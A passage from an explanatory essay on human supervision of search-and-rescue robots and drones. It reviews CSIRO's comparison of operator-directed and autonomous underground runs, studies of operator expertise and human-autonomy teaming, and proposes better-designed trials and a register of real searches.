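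One option in the template relies on the pilot, who must have a Part 107 certificate and enough flight hours. The other, for newer pilots, compares the forecast with the drone's limits. For example, if the maker gives a maximum wind speed, the forecast gusts must be below it. Where information is missing, the template makes a cautious assumption, such as that the drone can't fly in rain. If any piece of evidence fails, the pilot should reconsider the flight or find a way to reduce the risk.

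This is a good way to catch a forgotten battery or weather check, but the version based on the pilot relies too much on certificates. The pilot near Nogales might have failed a test of flight hours, but a more experienced one could have passed it and still found the levers in the wrong position. Neither version accounts for how many drones the pilot is already flying. These gaps are not surprising, because Hunter and colleagues present the template as a demonstration and leave out many hazards.

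For the six drones, the main claim would be that one supervisor can safely run them over this canyon tonight. It might need four supporting claims:

- **Weather.** The wind and temperature are within the drones' limits. The evidence is the forecast, though gusts in a canyon may be stronger than at the nearest weather station.
- **Battery.** Each drone can get home from the farthest point of its pattern. The evidence is logs from earlier flights in similar cold.
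- **Lost link.** A drone that loses contact stays out of the helicopter's airspace. The evidence is a test in which somebody cuts the link on purpose.
- **Intervention.** The supervisor can stop any drone before it hits something. The evidence is a timed exercise at night, with all six drones flying and the radio in use.

The claim that the supervisor can intervene in time needs the most evidence. A supervisor who fails 14 percent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of stopping the drone in time in all of 20 trials. To support a failure rate below 1 percent with the same confidence, the team would need about 300 successes in a row. It could run most of these trials in a simulator, but should repeat some with real drones, because a simulator may leave out screen glare or radio delay.

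## Whether human control improves missions, and what the studies leave out

A timed exercise can show whether a supervisor can stop a drone, but not whether the supervisor improves the search. Testing that requires sending the same machines over the same ground with and without a person directing them. CSIRO, the Australian agency whose operator once steered a robot into a corridor too steep for it, has made this comparison with real robots.

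### A contest to search underground

CSIRO took its rules from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021 with a final in a cavern in Kentucky. Robots had to search unfamiliar tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for objects such as ropes, backpacks, phones and a warm mannequin representing a survivor. A team scored a point for each object it named correctly and located to within 5 metres. In the last run, teams had an hour to find 40 hidden objects and could each submit only 45 reports, including wrong ones.

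This limit gave the operator an important job. CSIRO's detection software raised many false alarms in unfamiliar places, so the operator checked every detection before reporting it. The operator could also drive a robot, give it waypoints, or mark parts of the map as high priority and let the robots bid for the work. The team found this last method, called directed autonomy, the most effective. CSIRO tied for the top score and came second on the tie-breaker, the time of the last detection.

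*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports 16 missions run under similar rules. Four were hour-long runs in caves in Queensland, all with an operator, and the teams found 16 of 44 objects. The operators drove the robots for less than nine minutes of those four hours, mainly to send them to new areas, and found two of the 16 objects themselves by studying the map. Because the operators did so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots could manage alone.

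### Twelve runs in Brisbane

The other 12 missions tested this. Over three days at CSIRO's site in Brisbane, robots had 30 minutes per run to find 16 objects among ramps, rocks, stairs, narrow gaps and dead ends. Most runs used two tracked robots and one four-legged Spot, and one pair of runs added a second Spot. The researchers changed the course each day. On each course, two operators each did a directed run, intervening as they liked, and then an autonomous run, in which they had to let the robots explore by themselves.

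In the directed runs, the operators relied mostly on directed autonomy and used the joystick for only about two minutes per run. Their robots covered about 11 percent more ground and travelled 14 percent farther than the robots in the autonomous runs. They also detected their first object sooner, after 2:24 minutes on average compared with 3:02.

Robinson and colleagues report totals of 90 out of 96 objects for the directed runs and 81 out of 96 for the autonomous ones. Their results for the individual runs also add up to 90 for the directed runs, but to 79 for the autonomous ones.

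| Pair of runs | Directed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

The total of 81 seems to include two objects that the operator confirmed after time had run out, although according to the paper neither scored. A robot had detected one of them, a rope, with 31 seconds left, but the operator did not look at the picture until the run was over. Counting only the rope would give 80.

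### One narrow passage

Seven of the 11 objects that separate the two totals come from a single pair of runs on the second course, where an obstacle left only a narrow way through to one section. In the directed run, the operator got the robots past it. In the autonomous run, a robot got through the gap but then stopped because the software generated no new task for it there. The operator thought a couple of waypoints would probably have solved the problem, so a few seconds of human attention might have added several objects to that run's total.

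However, the robots found 14 objects in the other autonomous run on the same course, as many as in either directed run. Chance events therefore made as much difference to the robots' score as the operator seemed to. In the poorer autonomous run, for instance, one robot pulled at some temporary fencing, and a safety observer stopped it for about the last seven minutes.

Without that pair, the directed runs lead by 76 to 72, out of a possible 80. Three of the six pairs were ties, and the directed run was ahead in the other three. If direction made no difference, all three untied pairs would still favour the same side one time in four.

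The experiment could also understate the value of an operator. The robots found most of the objects whether or not anyone directed them, so an operator had little room to improve the result. In the caves, where the teams found barely a third of the objects, good direction might matter much more.

### A person in both conditions

The operator confirmed the "autonomous" robots' detections in every run, so the experiment compares two amounts of human involvement and provides little evidence of what robots could do with none. Without someone to reject false alarms, the autonomous teams might have used up their reports on rocks and shadows.

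In an autonomous run, the operators could also only confirm a detection that the software had named and located correctly, whereas in a directed run they could correct it. After the first run, an operator said that he had scored at least one object by clicking around the map to find its true position. Some of the directed runs' advantage may therefore come from better reports rather than better steering.

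The radio relays also complicate the comparison. CSIRO's robots could carry and drop relays, but an operator had to decide where, so the researchers placed the relays before the runs. This removed a task that the autonomous robots couldn't do, and it gave the operators in the directed runs better contact than they would have had in a real tunnel. It is hard to know which condition benefited more.

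### Reaching the survivor sooner, noticing later

An operator directing robots has less time to look at what they find. In the directed runs, the operator first looked at a detection an average of 1 minute 43 seconds after the robot made it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds in the autonomous runs. The operator then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit the report, compared with 31 seconds.

The mannequin shows what this could mean in a rescue. The times in the table are averages of the six runs of each kind, calculated from the individual results.

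| | Directed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| A robot detects the mannequin | 3:12 | 4:07 |
| The operator looks at the detection | 6:13 | 5:56 |

The directed robots reached the mannequin standing in for a survivor nearly a minute earlier, but the operator learned of it slightly later. In the first run, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator did not open the picture until more than ten minutes into the run.

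The order of the runs probably exaggerates this delay. The directed run always came first and the objects stayed in the same places, so by the autonomous run the operator had already seen all or most of them and could recognise them faster. The operators were also not told to confirm objects quickly. Still, in a collapsed building nobody can set out for a casualty until a person has seen the detection. A team with a second person available should probably have that person check detections rather than help to steer.

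### What the operators and observers added

Robinson and colleagues counted three safety failures, such as falls, in the autonomous runs and two in the directed ones. Five failures can't be split more evenly, so the count is no evidence that direction makes robots safer. They also report one failure per 371 minutes of robot time in the autonomous runs and one per 563 minutes in the directed runs. But each condition had six half-hour runs with three or four robots, which comes to only about 570 minutes of robot time, so the correct figures are nearer 190 and 285.

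A safety observer followed each robot in both conditions, ready to stop it. One operator said he could "offload that worry to them" and would have found the work more stressful without them. Each run with three robots therefore involved four people, one operator and three observers, not counting anyone who prepared the machines. An operator without observers might direct the robots more cautiously, or watch them so closely that detections waited even longer.

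The interviews suggest that operators intervene for reasons other than the robots' needs. One felt a stronger urge to step in on a day when earlier trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood, but the course was also harder and he wasn't sure which was the cause. Another recalled a cave run in which the operators took over because they didn't trust the software, then rolled the robots over and damaged them. After watching the three half-hour autonomous runs, the operators trusted the robots more and expected to intervene less, which is rather surprising because they were already experts with about 100 runs each.

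Robinson and colleagues still recommend teams of people and robots. That is sensible advice for difficult ground, because an operator can free a stuck robot with little effort. The 12 runs are too few to show how large the benefit usually is.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

A follow-up could vary who directs the robots and who reviews their detections. An operator would direct the robots in half of the runs, and nobody would direct them in the other half. Within each half, a separate reviewer would check the detections in some runs, and the operator would check them in the rest. Whoever reviews would have the same power to correct a report. The researchers would also count false reports, since each one may send people up a slope needlessly in a real search.

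Each run would need a new layout, so that nobody knew where the objects were, and the order of the conditions should vary. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes a design of this kind, in which participants monitored four software agents at four levels of automation. The levels ranged from identifying every target themselves to correcting the agents' decisions where necessary, and their order varied between participants.

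The main difficulty is the number of runs needed. If results vary as much as they did in CSIRO's six pairs, researchers would need about 20 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit of the same size. One comparison would then take 20 hours of running time, twice the total for all 16 of CSIRO's missions.

To learn what robots can do without help, researchers would also need runs in which the software submitted its own reports under the same limit.

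### How expertise changes intervention

Most fire services don't have operators who have done 100 runs. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested how less experienced people help a robot. They classed their 27 participants, staff and doctoral students from CSIRO and Monash University, as novice, intermediate or experienced.

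Each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels, and could help it once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint. Until then, the robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events. The researchers designed each tunnel to make the robot fail at a certain point, for example by getting stuck in a narrow section. When the participant placed a waypoint, the session stopped, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

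| | Novices (11) | Intermediates (11) | Experienced (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they stepped in | Earliest | Closer to the failure | Closer to the failure |
| Ground covered afterwards | No clear gain over the robot alone | More than the robot alone | More than the robot alone |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

Only 19 people answered the question about confidence. Among them, the novices were about as confident as the experienced group, although the novices' help did little good. A commander who chooses an operator by asking who feels comfortable with the robot could easily choose badly.

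The experienced participants tended to give the robot time to solve its own problem, and they set waypoints that led it away from the trouble. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent it into the narrow section it could not handle, an error that resembles CSIRO's steep-corridor accident.

In another tunnel, the robot alone covered more ground than it did with human help. It kept moving without serious difficulty until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Most participants, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. That would be useful when a robot is stuck, but a robot wouldn't ask for help with a mistake it didn't detect.

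### Why the novices may have looked worse than they are

The rule of one intervention per tunnel penalises people who act early. A novice who placed a waypoint before the robot reached its difficulty could not intervene again when it got there. In a real mission, that person could have tried again. CSIRO's own operators sometimes intervened briefly to get a robot past an obstacle, then returned it to autonomous exploration.

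The results are also less certain than the statistics make them look. Jiang and colleagues analysed 27 people in four tunnels as if they were 108 separate people, but someone who steps in early in one tunnel will probably do so in the next. The figures for the robot alone appear to come from a single run per tunnel, so a lucky or unlucky run could change the comparison. Differences between tunnels accounted for about four times as much of the variation in timing as expertise did.

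A better experiment would let people intervene as often as they liked and would run the unaided robot many times in each tunnel. In other runs, software would place a waypoint on open ground nearby at a random moment. If stuck robots recovered as often with these waypoints as with an operator's instructions, then any new instruction would have worked, and the operator's judgement added little. The researchers could then train the novices and retest them after 5, 10 and 20 hours, to help a fire service decide how much training to pay for.

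### Letting the robot drive

*I call shotgun!*, an earlier study with more encouraging results, describes more than 100 novices who used a robot for a real search task. They did better when the robot drove with their support than when they drove with the robot's help. They did best when they concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions. Novices may therefore be able to supervise a robot well if the interface keeps them from driving.

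Research outside rescue has found similar results. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 experiments on people working with AI. In one, people who corrected a machine's decisions but left the details to it got better results with less work than people with full manual control. In a driving simulation, software switched control between the person and the machine only when one of them was about to break a safety rule. This shared control did better than either driver alone.

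These results fit CSIRO's runs, in which operators seldom touched the joystick and were most useful at a single narrow gap. But the results come from very different tasks, and "occasional" could mean once a minute or once an hour. An experiment could limit operators to 2, 5 or 20 interventions per run and compare the outcomes.

The right comparison also depends on whom the machine would replace. Lyons and colleagues describe a drone simulation in which teams with a software member did as well as teams of human novices, but worse than a team with an expert. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on crews who work at a distance, reports that teams with a software member did worse than all-human teams at keeping a shared understanding of events, particularly when something unexpected happened. A machine may help a volunteer group that is short of trained people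 but still be a poor substitute for an experienced crew member.

CSIRO's experiment had no runs without robots, so it can't show whether a service should buy them. To test that, a trial would give one group of searchers robots and another group extra people or dogs at the same cost, then have both search similar ground.

### Who takes part, and for how long

O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature*, found 76 experiments in which people and autonomous software had distinct roles and depended on each other. They report clear and consistent findings in some areas. They most wanted future work to explain how factors such as training or communication lead to a team's results. CSIRO's runs illustrate the problem, because nobody can tell how much of the gain came from steering, from corrected reports or from luck at one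 gap.

The later review by Kargarnovin and colleagues covers 104 studies published from 2015 to 2025. Only 11 studies, or 11 percent, concerned emergency response and public safety, compared with 19 percent that used games and entertainment. One of those 11 was about responding to cyberattacks. The division of control between person and machine was a main subject in eight of the 104 studies.

Those counts probably understate the research on rescue robots. Kargarnovin and colleagues searched for "human-AI teaming" and "human-AI collaboration", so they could easily have missed papers that use terms such as "robot" or "drone" instead. They also didn't grade the studies' quality or record how many used real machines, how long the trials lasted or who took part.

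Some experiments already described give an idea of the answers.

| Study | Who took part | Machines | Length of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | 2 expert operators | Real robots | 30 minutes |
| Jiang and colleagues | 27 staff and students | Simulated robot | Until the first intervention |
| Chiou and colleagues, university building | 12 people | Real robot | About 6 minutes |
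| Spenceley and Mehta | 42 people, mostly young adults | Robot secretly run by a researcher | 3 minutes |
| Verhagen and colleagues, firefighting | 72 people, mostly under 35 | Simulated robots | Up to 15 minutes |
| Ji and colleagues, with approval | 10 drone operators | Simulated drones | About 8 minutes |
| Hunt and colleagues | 34 people online | Simulated drones | 7 seconds |

The table isn't a random sample of the field, but none of its trials lasts longer than half an hour. Only Peschel's study of camera control, whose participants were emergency responders, included a group of working rescuers.

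Simulation makes much larger studies possible. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* reports on 113 teams of three people who searched collapsed buildings in the computer game Minecraft. Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human one, and 84 had one of six kinds of AI adviser. The two missions included some problems a real team might face, with rubble falling in one and the shared map going blank in the other. But the game couldn't reproduce a robot catching its tracks on a fence, as happened in one of CSIRO's runs. Samples this large are useful for choosing between two displays, but a simulation can't show how well either display would work with wet gloves and a poor radio link.

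### Rescuers and long shifts

Working rescuers may not know a robot as well as its developers do, and unlike students, they may have other duties to attend to while operating it. Researchers could train crews from several fire services for a fixed number of hours, then test them immediately afterwards, three months later and at the end of a season. The tests should include the crew's other duties, such as answering the radio and reporting to a commander. If skill fades within three months, a service that uses its robot twice a year needs either regular practice or an outside specialist.

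Short trials also miss changes in how people use a machine over time. Kargarnovin and colleagues report that participants in simulated rescues let the machine do more by itself as they got used to it. A ten-minute trial therefore mostly measures how people treat an unfamiliar machine, and can't show whether they would later trust it too much or just stop wasting effort on it. The same review describes experiments in which an update made an AI more accurate but its team worse, because people no longer knew when to expect its errors. A service that updates its search software before each season could have the same problem.

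For surveillance, the missing study would run for months in a real control room. Researchers would insert test events, such as a staff member walking along a fence at night, without telling the operator when. Two per shift over 60 shifts would give 120 events. If the team caught 90 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, precise enough to reveal a serious decline between the first month and the third. The events would have to stay rare, because an operator who expects a test every hour will be unusually alert.

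A study of lost contact would be simpler. CSIRO placed its relays in advance to keep communications reasonable. Researchers could repeat the comparison but cut the link for random periods of one to ten minutes. Operators might then give broader instructions beforehand. They might also return to an outdated map and send a robot back over ground it had already searched.

### Learning from real searches

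Real emergencies appear in the research mostly as single cases, like the man found alive in Poland or the climber's helmet on Monviso. Successful searches are more likely to become papers and news stories than searches that found nothing, so these cases can't show how often a method works.

A register of searches would be a cheap improvement. For each flight, the team would record who or what chose the area, what the software marked, when a person looked at it, and how many people the operation used. When rescuers later found the missing person, they could check whether a drone had already passed over the spot. Over a few years, these checks would give a miss rate for real terrain, which a commander needs to decide when to leave a canyon. The rate would be somewhat too high, because some people would have walked to the spot after the drone had gone.

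A register still couldn't show which arrangement is better, because teams probably use more automation in some kinds of search than in others. To find out, a rescue service would have to assign arrangements at random. For example, the operator might review the software's marks during the flight in some searches, and a second person might review them in others. Random assignment would be acceptable only if experienced commanders had no good reason to prefer either arrangement and could switch whenever a search required it.

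Such a trial would have to be large. If drones found the missing person in 10 percent of searches under one arrangement and 15 percent under the other, researchers would need about 700 searches under each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The Norwegian Red Cross, which carried out almost 1,500 drone searches in 2025, could do that in about a year. To detect an improvement from 10 to 12 percent, it would need about 3,800 searches under each arrangement, which would take roughly five years. A trial that measured the time between a detection and a person's first look at it would produce a result much sooner, because a single search can produce dozens of detections.
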